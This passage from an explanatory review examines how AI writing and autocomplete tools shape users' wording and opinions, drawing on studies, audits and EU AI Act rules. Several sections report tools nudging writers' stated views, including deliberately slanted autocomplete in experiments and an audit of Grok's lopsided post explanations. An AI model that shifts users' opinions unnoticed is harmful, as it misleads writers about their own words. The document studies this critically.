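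Something similar could happen with predictive text. If 53% of writers praise a restaurant at a given point in a review and 47% criticize it, a keyboard that offers only the most likely phrase will always offer praise. Showing several different suggestions, as Smart Reply did, would reduce the problem.

People who learned from other people showed no such growth. Participants who had studied the first participants' answers called 54.8% of new groups sad, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. The people who then worked with these participants' answers changed their own answers only slightly.

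The same process can also improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate program, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. By the researchers' measure, the two programs were equally influential, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

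Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. People who saw these pictures later picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before seeing them. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that participants' judgements became more stereotyped about gender when GPT-3.5 gave recommendations that reinforced stereotypes. The researchers had instructed the model to do this, so the result shows how a model can influence people but not how it picks up a bias from them.

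Neither set of experiments used the second group's judgements to train another program, so they can't show whether a bias would keep growing, level off or fade. People's bias in the faces task also tended to disappear with practice when they worked alone, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the learned bias lasts. Writing tools could plausibly feed a bias back into later models, because developers train new models on text that people wrote with older ones. But developers also train them on a great deal of other text, and can correct a bias once they find it.

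## What writers say they want from these tools

When a tool changes someone's words, how much that matters depends partly on whether the writer minds. Researchers have asked writers whether text written with a tool's help sounds like them and how much control they had over it. They have also asked about *psychological ownership*, the feeling that the text is "mine", regardless of who holds the copyright.

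### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 native English speakers to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of a draft by GPT-3, chose one of three drafts, or accepted the only draft offered. They then posted each card on a blog-style website and filled in the author field.

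Participants mostly said the AI postcards belonged to the AI. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI as an author, and most of the others signed only their own name. The researchers named this effect after human ghostwriters, who write for other people without credit.

In a second experiment, 96 people chose the author from a menu that listed "AI" and "GPT-3" alongside their own name, and 71 credited the AI. The blank author field in the earlier experiment may therefore explain much of the failure to credit the AI there, since people are used to filling that field with a person's name. But ChatGPT came out shortly before the second experiment, so these participants may also have been more used to the idea of AI writing.

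The same 96 people received another postcard, supposedly from a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 credited a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit humans more readily than AI. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only eight people. The paper also reports a test statistic of 31.92, but the statistic for the test it names can't exceed 8 with those counts.

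Participants gave different reasons for not mentioning the AI. One saw nothing to disclose because the AI was "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Another thought people would be offended "if they thought I couldn't be bothered". In the second experiment, 59 of the 96 participants thought that labels on AI-written text should be compulsory.

### A bolder request than the writer's own

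Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, analysed emails from 738 adults in the United States who imagined asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4 that sounded either self-assured or hesitant.

People took more from the self-assured assistant, which supplied 55% of their text on average, compared with 45% for the hesitant one. But they felt less ownership of the result:

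| Share of writers who agreed, or answered "a lot" or "a great deal" | Hesitant: men | Hesitant: women and non-binary people | Self-assured: men | Self-assured: women and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message is mine | 55.6% | 53.5% | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| I controlled the final version | 73.0% | 80.2% | 59.6% | 70.7% |
| The assistant sounded like me | 42.8% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

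The researchers expected the self-assured style to suit men better and to make women and non-binary people feel less included. They found no such difference. Both groups were slightly more likely to say the self-assured assistant sounded like them, though this could be due to chance. A mismatch between the assistant's style and the writer's therefore doesn't easily explain the loss of ownership.

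Kadoma and colleagues suggest that the self-assured assistant suited the task, so people relied on it more and felt less in control. A writer may reasonably decide to sound bolder than usual when asking for a promotion.

Relying on the assistant also seemed to reduce some people's sense of agency more than others'. The researchers combined the answers on control and ownership into a five-point score for agency. Their statistical model predicts that going from no AI text to all AI text would lower this score by about 2.8 points for a woman who felt the assistant was least like her, but by only about 0.1 for a woman who felt it was most like her. However, participants answered all these questions after writing, so people who had enjoyed the task may have given higher ratings on all of them.

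### Suggestions in the writer's own style

If writers' sense of ownership depends on feeling that the assistant sounds like them, a tool that imitates their style might restore some of it. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested this with 176 people. Each wrote an email alone, a proposal with sentence suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a style coach that used the same model. Suggestions appeared only when the writer asked.

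Writers felt less ownership of the proposal and cover letter they wrote with AI than of the email, by 1.03 and 0.85 points respectively on a seven-point scale. They also found the assisted tasks about 0.9 points less demanding. Nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI, so some of the drop in ownership may come from the type of document. A cover letter can feel formulaic whoever writes it.

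The test of personalization is more convincing because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. Half of them supplied a sample of their writing, and the software matched its suggestions to five features of that sample, such as tone and sentence structure. These writers reported 0.43 points more ownership of the assisted texts and took about five percentage points more from the AI.

Draxler and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in ownership between people with a personalized model and people with an ordinary one. Their groups had only about 15 people each, and they told everyone that the model was personalized. In Zhang's experiment, only the personalized group supplied a writing sample, so some of that group's gain could come from believing that the tool had learned their style.

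Better imitation of the writer's voice probably helped too. Without it, "Emma" used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", and sometimes sounded more confident than the surrounding text. But writers could also find it harder to notice an idea that isn't theirs when the suggestion is in their own voice.

### When every keystroke is expensive

Nearly everyone in these experiments could have written the text without much trouble. Composing a message takes much longer for people who use speech-generating devices, which read typed messages aloud. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users communicate at about 12 to 18 words a minute, while other people speak at 125 to 185. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rate can be as low as two words a minute. The conversation may have moved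 on by the time a reply is ready.

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, which lets people type heavily abbreviated text and uses language models to predict the full words and phrases. Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, used it to type with their eyes 29% to 60% faster than with older methods. Nineteen people without such disabilities tried it by hand on a phone. They also saved keystrokes, but their overall speed changed little, so the benefit depends on how much effort each keystroke takes.

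In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 device users tried phrases suggested by a language model. They thought the phrases could save time and physical and mental effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style. Weinberg, who lost the ability to speak at 15, describes a similar wish about voices. Growing up in Argentina, he could find only Mexican and Spanish accents on his tablet. He now often shows people his typed text instead, so that they imagine the tone themselves.

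Weinberg's team tested how much control people would give up to make a joke in time. Five device users tried several AI tools in role-played conversations. The tool that let them select the remark they wanted to joke about received the best ratings for matching what they meant. But none of the five rated it helpful for producing jokes, and two struggled to scroll through the conversation with a joystick or their eyes. Four tried another tool that simply produced a joke, and three of them called it effective while one was neutral.

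Weinberg and colleagues conclude that device users will give up some control for speed when timing is critical, but their study of five people in invented conversations can't show how common this is. One participant often read the suggestions and then typed their own joke, so even a fast tool didn't always replace the user's words.

The case for strong assistance is that an approximate sentence can be more useful than an exact one that comes too late, and that without help the user may say nothing at all. But users may also accept an approximate sentence because they are exhausted. Frisch and colleagues expect that people may accept longer predictions as they tire, and suggest that software could offer more of them at those moments. That would reduce the effort of typing when the user has the least energy to check the result.

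Device users also have more to lose if listeners doubt that the words are theirs. Weinberg and colleagues report that Valencia's participants worried people would think they couldn't communicate or weren't making an effort. *Let's look before we leap*, by the communication app maker AssistiveWare, notes that device users already face this suspicion. It adds that they often want to say statistically unlikely things, which is where language models are weakest.

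Training a model on the user's own messages might help, but it creates a privacy risk. *I, Robot?* (2025) examines what happens when a model trained on one device user's entire message history repeats personal information from one setting in another.

### Help with tone, spelling and a second language

Some people would rather be warned about their words than have them replaced. In *Digital Aids for Social Media in Adults With Traumatic Brain Injury*, Sullivan, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 39 adults with moderate to severe brain injuries to try five browser aids for Facebook, each for three days. One aid checked a post's spelling, grammar and tone, and whether it might seem hostile.

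Participants liked these checks most. One said that the tone check "made me think twice" before posting a comment. Another found it inaccurate and worried that "I might let my guard down and depend on it". Eleven of the 39 participants would use the writing aid in daily life, while 21 would use the aid that filtered posts and 21 the one that reduced distractions. Technical faults may explain part of the gap, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean people objected to software judging their tone.

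Before the trial, one participant said they sometimes typed "basement" when they meant "baseball". They liked existing tools that highlight a possible error and let them decide whether to change it. People with dyslexia may also write the wrong real word, or misspell a word so heavily that a simple checker can't recognize it. A highlight may not be enough for them, because they still have to find the correct word. They may reasonably prefer a tool that corrects the whole sentence, even if it occasionally makes the wrong correction.

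Second-language writers can have a similar reason to want more than minimal edits. In Röttger's experiment, AI help made writers more likely to pass as native speakers. A job applicant who expects an employer to penalize unusual phrasing may want that help, but may also find it harder to notice when a fluent rewrite changes a claim.

The ownership experiments are a poor guide to what these writers want. Draxler's team recruited only native English speakers, and Zhang's recruited people with degrees from one of three English-speaking countries to ensure they could write professionally in English. A person who struggles to write at all may feel that a heavily assisted text is closer to what they meant than anything they could have written alone.

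### Names marked as mistakes

People whose names a spell checker rejects have a simpler request. They want the software to leave a correct word alone. Phones tend to turn Cathal Wogan's first name into "Cathedral" or "Catholic", according to The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024). In *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?*, the journalist Shah (2024) says people have expected her to answer to "Dirty", "Dorito" and "Duty", among other substitutes for "Dhruti".

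Wogan represents I Am Not A Typo, a British campaign that began in 2024. It tested 13,532 names of children in England and Wales in Microsoft Word's UK dictionary, and Word flagged 5,492 of them, or 41%, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update*. Word flagged Esmae, which parents gave to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which had 36 uses in the same period. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) reports the campaign's finding that spell checkers flagged 42% of the names given to babies in Northern Ireland in 2022.

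These percentages count each name once, however many children have it. Common names are more likely to be in a dictionary, so the share of children affected was probably smaller. A separate campaign survey also produced a figure of 41%, for UK adults who said that software had changed or flagged their own name (MadTech Mag, 2025). Among people aged 16 to 24, it was 62%, according to BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect*. About one in ten of those affected called the changes racist.

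Microsoft agreed to change its UK dictionaries in December 2025, according to the campaign's account in Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*. It added hundreds of names and made the software better at recognizing likely names that aren't listed. When the campaign repeated its test, Microsoft's apps flagged only 2% of names. The company has acknowledged that repeatedly flagging someone's name "sends an unintended message that their identity does not belong".

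The fix has a small drawback, because a dictionary that accepts the Welsh name Efa won't flag it when someone meant to type "Eva". The campaign could cite official birth records to show that the names were real, but speakers of a dialect have no equivalent record for their grammar. A Scottish writer who types "the car needs washed" is following a local rule, but a grammar checker may change it to "needs washing". Some speakers would welcome that in a job application but resent it in a message to a friend.

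### Consent or inattention

People whose names a tool misspells want the change undone. It is harder to tell what other writers want, because they often keep text that they say isn't theirs. In Kadoma's study, participants took the most text from the assistant that left them feeling the least ownership of their writing. In Röttger's study, writers mostly disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they usually preferred the AI paragraphs that made them seem so.

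Accepting an edit can be interpreted as consenting to it. A writer who accepts an edit gets everything in it, and may dislike one part but care more about the clearer wording or the saved effort. Someone can want to own every sentence in principle and still accept help in practice. Most of Kadoma's participants also felt that they controlled the final version, even when they used the self-assured assistant.

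People may be accepting changes they haven't noticed. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the preprint of Williams-Ceci's experiments, reports that most participants were unaware that the suggestions had influenced them. If writers don't know what is changing, their feeling of control is weak evidence that they consented to it.

A study of 104 Facebook users (abstract on the same National Science Foundation page as the preprint) offers some indirect support. The users received suggestions for their security and privacy settings, and those who also did some reflective writing were less likely to accept the suggestions, including Facebook's own defaults. Choosing a setting differs from choosing a sentence, but the result suggests that people accept fewer suggestions when they stop to think.

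Each reading is probably right about different changes. People who use a whole AI postcard know that they didn't write it, so inattention can't explain why they sign it. But someone who accepts a polished paragraph may easily miss that "could" has become "will". A tired device user may also notice the wrong word and send the sentence anyway because correcting it takes too long.

Surveys can establish that people felt less ownership or would dislike a certain kind of change, but general questions about control can't establish what a writer noticed when accepting a particular sentence. Frisch and colleagues propose having device users review logs of their own messages and rate how accurately the AI-assisted ones expressed what they meant. Researchers could do the same with other writers by showing them each change and asking whether they had noticed it and would keep it. Asking would draw attention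 to the change, so the answers would show what people want when they look closely, which may differ from what they would choose in a hurry.

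## Who decides the default wording

Dictionary editors, engineers, paid raters, product managers and sometimes the writer's employer may each have narrowed the options before a suggestion appears, so the writer sees only the wording that remains. Writers who accept suggestions in a hurry leave more of the decision to these people.

### Words a keyboard won't offer

Dictionary makers decide which words count as correct, and parents have discovered that software marks their children's names as errors when the dictionary omits them. Keyboard makers also keep lists of words that their software recognizes but doesn't suggest.

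In 2013 the Daily Beast tested the iPhone's spelling correction and found roughly 14,000 words that the phone accepted when typed correctly but would not offer as corrections. They included "abortion", "rape", "murder" and "virginity". Later that year Wired described a similar list in Android's keyboard, with more than 1,400 words, including "preggers" and "uterus". Users of Google's keyboard can turn off the setting that blocks potentially offensive suggestions.

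The argument for keeping a list of words that a phone won't insert is that changing "rope" to "rape" does more harm than leaving a typing error alone. The objection is that these lists also include ordinary medical and legal words, so a patient or a crime reporter gets the least help with the words they most need to get right. Most users also don't know the lists exist.

Apple's handling of swear words shows that a vendor can give way to its users. For years the iPhone changed the most common English swear word to "ducking", and people who wanted the original had to add it as a text shortcut. In June 2023 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, announced that the keyboard would learn the word from people who used it. The same update briefly underlined each automatic correction and let the user tap to reverse it. The underlining restored something like the notice that Gorin's SPELL printed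 in the 1970s.

A personal dictionary is the one list that writers control. It can keep a tool from correcting a surname or a swear word, but it doesn't affect which phrases a model tends to suggest or what instructions a company gives the model.

### An investor called "him"

Those preferences come first from the training data. Reuters reported in November 2018 that when a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week," Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The model had learned from text in which investors were usually men. Google's engineers tried several fixes, found none reliable, and stopped the tool from suggesting gendered pronouns. A product manager told Reuters that the ban affected fewer than 1% of suggestions.

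Google banned gendered pronouns from its suggestions because it judged that guessing someone's gender wrongly causes more offence than most errors. The ban barely inconveniences writers, who can type "her" in three keystrokes, but it removes only the most visible sign of what the model learned. A model that associates investors with men could still suggest different adjectives or activities for them, and nobody can block all of those with a list.

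Preference training adds another group of people, the raters whose judgements the model is trained to satisfy. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. It screened them for how well they recognized sensitive content and gave them written guidelines, so its own staff also shaped the ratings. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that such a small group couldn't represent everyone the model would affect. People from different countries or professions, for example, may disagree about whether a request sounds rude.

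### Inclusive language and company style

Some tools openly suggest changes to a writer's choice of words. In 2022 Google Docs began prompting business customers to consider more inclusive alternatives, such as "police officers" for "policemen" and "property owner" for "landlord". When Vice's technology site, Motherboard, tested the feature on an interview in which a former Ku Klux Klan leader used racial slurs, it made no suggestions.

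Google meant its prompts to help people avoid wording that might exclude some readers. Silkie Carlo, director of the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, called them intrusive "speech-policing". Google replied that its models learn from how people write and can pick up their biases, and that it might never find a complete solution. Microsoft, whose Editor tool has similar checks, told its own critics that the checks were optional and that Editor didn't make the changes itself.

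Carlo's objection has some force, because a warning from software that a company requires its staff to use can feel like an official ruling. But these prompts are easier to resist than most influences in this field, because the writer can see the original word, the proposed replacement and the reason for it, and can ignore the suggestion. When a rewriting button replaces "landlord" along with 40 other words, it doesn't point out or explain the change.

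Employers can also set their own rules, as they did with printed house style guides. Grammarly lets administrators of business accounts choose tones that suit the company's brand and create a style guide that flags certain terms and suggests approved ones. An airline could ask for "guests" instead of "passengers" and for replies that sound warm but not casual. Grammarly advertises consistency as the benefit, and an employer has a reasonable claim to decide how its customer service sounds.

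A company has a weaker claim to decide the wording when employees write on their own behalf. Suppose an engineer uses the company's account to warn a manager about a safety fault, and the tool marks the message as too negative for the brand. The engineer can dismiss the suggestion, but may reasonably take it as a sign of what the company wants to hear. If they soften the warning, the manager sees only a mild concern and can't tell that a tone rule meant for messages to customers influenced the wording.

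### One instruction on X

Product teams also write the instructions that a model receives with each request. Users rarely see these, but X has published the ones behind its "Explain this post" feature, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used them to audit the feature. When a reader presses a button on someone else's post, Grok, the model built into X, supplies background information. The feature can't change the post, but it may change how readers interpret it.

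The researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. To recreate the feature, they sent each post to a version of Grok 4.1 with X's instructions and let the model search X and the web. They ran each post five times, and Grok returned three one-sentence claims per run, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

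When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half supporting and 4% opposing when a post was pro-life. The estimated gap in support, from a statistical model that allowed for the repeated runs, was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

The researchers removed, in turn, each of the four guidelines in X's instructions on what makes a good explanation. The guideline that asks for context and backstory made the claims more neutral, and the one that asks for scientific studies made them less neutral. The only guideline with a clearly lopsided effect was the one that asks Grok for "truthful and based insights" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval) and tells it to challenge mainstream narratives. Including it widened the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining gap could have been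 due to chance.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this result. Grok may treat the pro-choice position as the mainstream one and look for material against it, though the audit didn't test that explanation. A product team could write a general instruction about tone, check it on a few unrelated posts and never notice how it affects posts about abortion.

The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016. A model judged the claims, and a claim that supports one side can still be accurate. The researchers didn't measure whether reading the explanations changed anyone's mind. But the evidence about the guideline is stronger than the evidence about the overall lean, because the researchers changed only the instructions and kept the same posts, model and judge. Outsiders could run this test because X had published its instructions, but they can't run it on a writing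 tool whose maker keeps its instructions secret.

### LinkedIn replaces its rewriting button

A platform can also decide that a tool changes too much. On 30 July 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would drop "enhance your post", the rewriting button that Tsirtsis's team had imitated in its tests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that this was one of several measures against "AI slop", or low-quality generated content, including a button for reporting it and stronger detection of automated accounts. Hari Srinivasan, the chief product officer, said that using AI wasn't always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it.

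LinkedIn doesn't seem to have given a separate reason for removing the button. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, attributes the decision to growing backlash from users, and TechCentral.ie (2026) says that the company's own writing tools had contributed to the flood of poor posts. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from journalists, and neither concerns a shift in people's opinions. LinkedIn removed the button shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper to a conference, but nothing suggests that the paper prompted the decision.

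The replacement, Post Proofreader, is for paying members. It marks each proposed change before applying it, which LinkedIn says lets users "stay in control" of their content. Hutchinson writes that LinkedIn presents the tool as a way to improve a post's language without adding ideas the user didn't have, and describes the new name as a rebranding of a somewhat similar function. Whether the tool only proofreads will depend on the edits it makes. European law now also distinguishes proofreading from edits that go further.

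### What counts as standard editing in EU law

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can recognize it as generated or altered by AI. They must also provide a way to detect it. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video.

The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) traces this extension to Article 111(4), a new provision in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The package came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the extension has now ended, so the duty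 applies to both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

Providers don't have to mark a writing tool's output if the tool performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as separate exceptions, so a tool needs to meet only one. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example through small edits to grammar, readability or format. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the text in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

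Applied to writing tools, the Commission's definitions and examples give roughly this division:

| What the tool does | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Supplies a single word | No, too short to be covered |
| Corrects spelling or grammar | No |
| Makes minor stylistic changes that keep the meaning and style | No |
| Translates a text | No |
| Turns a disabled person's own input into speech or text without changing its meaning | No |
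| Summarizes a text | Yes |
| Rewrites a text, changing its style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Drafts a new text | Yes |

The rule therefore doesn't cover autocorrect, but it does cover the parent's request for "a post in favour of AI at our school". The exemption for assistive technology will matter to people who use speech-generating devices, because listeners already doubt that the words are the user's own. The exemption covers tools that only transform what the person put in, so a device that composes a joke for its user may not qualify.

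Rewriting is the hardest case. Under the Commission's definition, an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes meaning, style *or* intent. But the Commission's example of a rewrite that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning. A button that makes a post more formal without changing its argument would go beyond standard editing under the definition, but might not need a mark judging by the example. The parent's more confident version is easier to classify because dropping the condition changed the meaning.

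The Commission says that if a system can both draft text and make minor corrections, the marking duty doesn't apply to the minor corrections. Some results from Gmail's Help Me Write would therefore need a mark and others wouldn't. To separate them, software would have to judge whether an edit had changed the meaning, which the classifiers and embeddings in the tests of AI editing could do only imperfectly. A cautious provider might therefore mark everything.

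The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission says that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case.

### What a mark can tell a reader

A watermark, one common way to mark text, slightly changes which likely words a model produces, leaving a pattern that software can detect later. The law has thus become another influence on default wording. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models and expects no practical effect on its quality or content. Critics argue that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse.

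Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The critics may be right in principle, but in a longer text a model can often choose between two words that work equally well. The threshold also suggests that watermarks will be of little use for the sentence completions and short posts in most of the experiments on opinion.

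A mark also provides limited information. It can help someone find out that AI generated or altered a text, but it doesn't record the original or show in which direction the edit changed it. A writer about to accept a stronger version of their opinion learns nothing from it. Readers need software to check for the mark unless a platform displays it.

Article 50(4) requires visible labels, but mostly on other material. It applies to "deployers", who use AI in a professional capacity, and covers text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as a review. The parent posting on the school forum is acting privately, so they don't have to label the post.

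### Does the law cover a shift in opinion?

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who include the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, argue that these rules leave a serious gap because it is probably legal for a platform to offer a tool that moves its users' posts towards one side of a debate. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, Wachter calls this a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with".

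They reach this conclusion by reviewing the provisions that might apply. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether that includes testing for edits that favour one side. Makers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the large-scale spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, but a post edited to be slightly more supportive of gun control does not fit any of these categories.

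Stricter rules apply to systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A button for improving posts isn't intended to do that, even if it has that effect. Even if a regulator classified such a button as high-risk, the obligations would begin in December 2027 at the earliest, according to the dates in Uuk's newsletter.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, looks more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including negative effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that biased edits could have such effects, but doubt that judges would classify the edits as a systemic risk without evidence of the harm. They also note that regulators have tended to focus on false or misleading content. That focus could miss an edited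 post that is accurate and lawful but differs from what its writer thinks.

The paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its marking duty has applied since August 2026. This doesn't undermine the paper's main argument, because a mark doesn't correct or even reveal a bias.

The European Commission reads the connection between the two laws more generously, though it hasn't answered the Oxford argument directly. In its guidelines, it says that marks can help very large platforms meet their duty to address the risks of AI-generated or manipulated content, which it describes as harm to democratic processes, civic discourse and elections, "including through disinformation". The word "including" implies that disinformation is only one way such content can do harm. On that reading, a regulator could ask a platform to assess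 a biased editing tool even if every post the tool produced were true.

Another possible route is Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans manipulative systems and can apply to a system's effects as well as its purpose. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make an informed decision. A deliberately slanted autocomplete that hides its instructions, like the ones in Jakesch's experiment, is closer to this description than an ordinary polishing tool. But the ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and it would be hard to argue that a small shift in a survey answer meets that requirement.

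The two sides therefore disagree less than the phrase "accountability gap" suggests. The Digital Services Act is broad enough to cover biased editing if someone can show that it affects public debate, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say this link still needs research. Their evidence comes from edits and simulations, and only the platforms have records of what users typed, what the tool offered and what they posted.

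The same Act gives approved researchers the right to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, which could help produce the missing evidence. In December 2025, however, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing researchers' access to its public data.

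## Trials of ways to keep the writer's meaning

Researchers have tried to keep AI-assisted text closer to what its writer thinks by warning the writer, changing the model or its instructions, and redesigning the screen where suggestions appear.

### Warning the writer

A warning is easy to add because the tool itself doesn't have to change. In a follow-up to their main experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave another 669 writers the same task and showed most of them a pop-up message about how AI changes a text. Writers had to acknowledge it before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own. One version mentioned changes that writers tend to welcome, such as clearer text. Another mentioned changes they tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, and a third mentioned both.

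None of the messages reliably changed what writers did. Writers in the control group, who saw no message, edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 57.8% of cases. The warnings in Williams-Ceci's experiments also failed.

The researchers conclude that writers probably don't accept these paragraphs out of ignorance. That seems right about ignorance of the general tendency. But a writer can believe a warning that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" and still miss the change, because the warning doesn't show which sentence is responsible.

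### Telling the model to keep the writer's position

Röttger's team then tried to prevent the exaggeration before the writer saw the text. They recruited 769 writers, who each listed reasons for their views on three political statements, and 2,543 readers to rate the results. Each writer received one AI paragraph generated as usual, one generated with an extra instruction and one that software chose from several drafts.

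The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's position. Ordinary AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.2 points for paragraphs produced with the instruction. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The instruction may have helped a little, but most of the exaggeration remained.

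Karpo and Chernodub had more success with detailed instructions for correcting grammar, but their models were given the writer's own sentences to preserve. Röttger's models were given only a list of reasons, and an instruction to keep the strength of an opinion doesn't specify how strong the opinion was.

### Choosing among several drafts

The third method estimated that missing strength using two *reward models*, programs that predict how people will rate a text. The researchers trained both on readers' ratings from the main experiment.

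One reward model predicted where readers would place the author of an AI paragraph, from 0 (strongly against the statement) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other took the writer's list of reasons and predicted where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. When a writer submitted a list, the language model produced two sets of five drafts. The software scored each draft and selected the one with the lowest penalty:

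penalty = *w* × | *E*(draft) − *E*(writer) |

*E* measures how extreme a position seems by its distance from the midpoint of 50. The weight *w* is 0.688 if the draft seems more extreme than the writer and 0.448 if it seems milder, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

Suppose the software predicts that the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A draft at 80 is 10 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 6.9. A draft at 58 is 12 points too mild but gets a penalty of only 5.4, so the software would choose it over the draft at 80. The formula compares only distance from the middle, so a draft at 30 would get no penalty even though it argues for the other side. The method therefore relies on the language model to get the side right.

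On new examples, the reward model that worked from lists of reasons made predictions that were off by 9.3 points on average, more than the average exaggeration of 7.4 points it was meant to correct. The method still reduced the average exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

Writers liked the result less. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for ordinary AI paragraphs.

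### Why the wanted and unwanted changes come together

The likely reason is that the milder drafts also lost some of what writers wanted. These drafts still made writers seem more confident, but the gain was 27.3% smaller than with ordinary AI paragraphs. The gain in clarity was 26.9% smaller and the gain in apparent knowledge 16.7% smaller.

Readers form these impressions from the same words, so a draft that keeps a writer's hedges avoids the exaggeration but loses some of the polish. In Röttger's data, the more closely an impression correlated with seeming extreme, the more the method reduced AI's effect on it (*r* = 0.72).

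The writer lost some useful clarity, but some of the extra confidence was never in the writer's own paragraph, so removing it made the text more faithful. The software had only one target. It might keep more of the clarity if it scored drafts for clarity too, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Writing a position first

Changes to the interface can affect how much of the text comes from the writer. Trials of these changes have mostly measured how much AI text people used and whether the result felt like their own. Both are indirect signs of whether the text says what they meant.

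In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that made people start their essays themselves. They asked 398 people to write about the four-day working week. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one that coached them from the start but wouldn't write text for them until their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. The chatbot's exact words made up 47% of the average essay with the ordinary chatbot and 27% with the restricted one.

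The lock may have worked mainly by delaying access. In another group, the chatbot unlocked after the same delays regardless of what participants had written, and their essays contained a similar share of AI text (25%). That comparison is weak because the researchers recruited this group separately, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without the chatbot ever unlocking, some because of a technical fault. The essays were about equally varied in all the groups.

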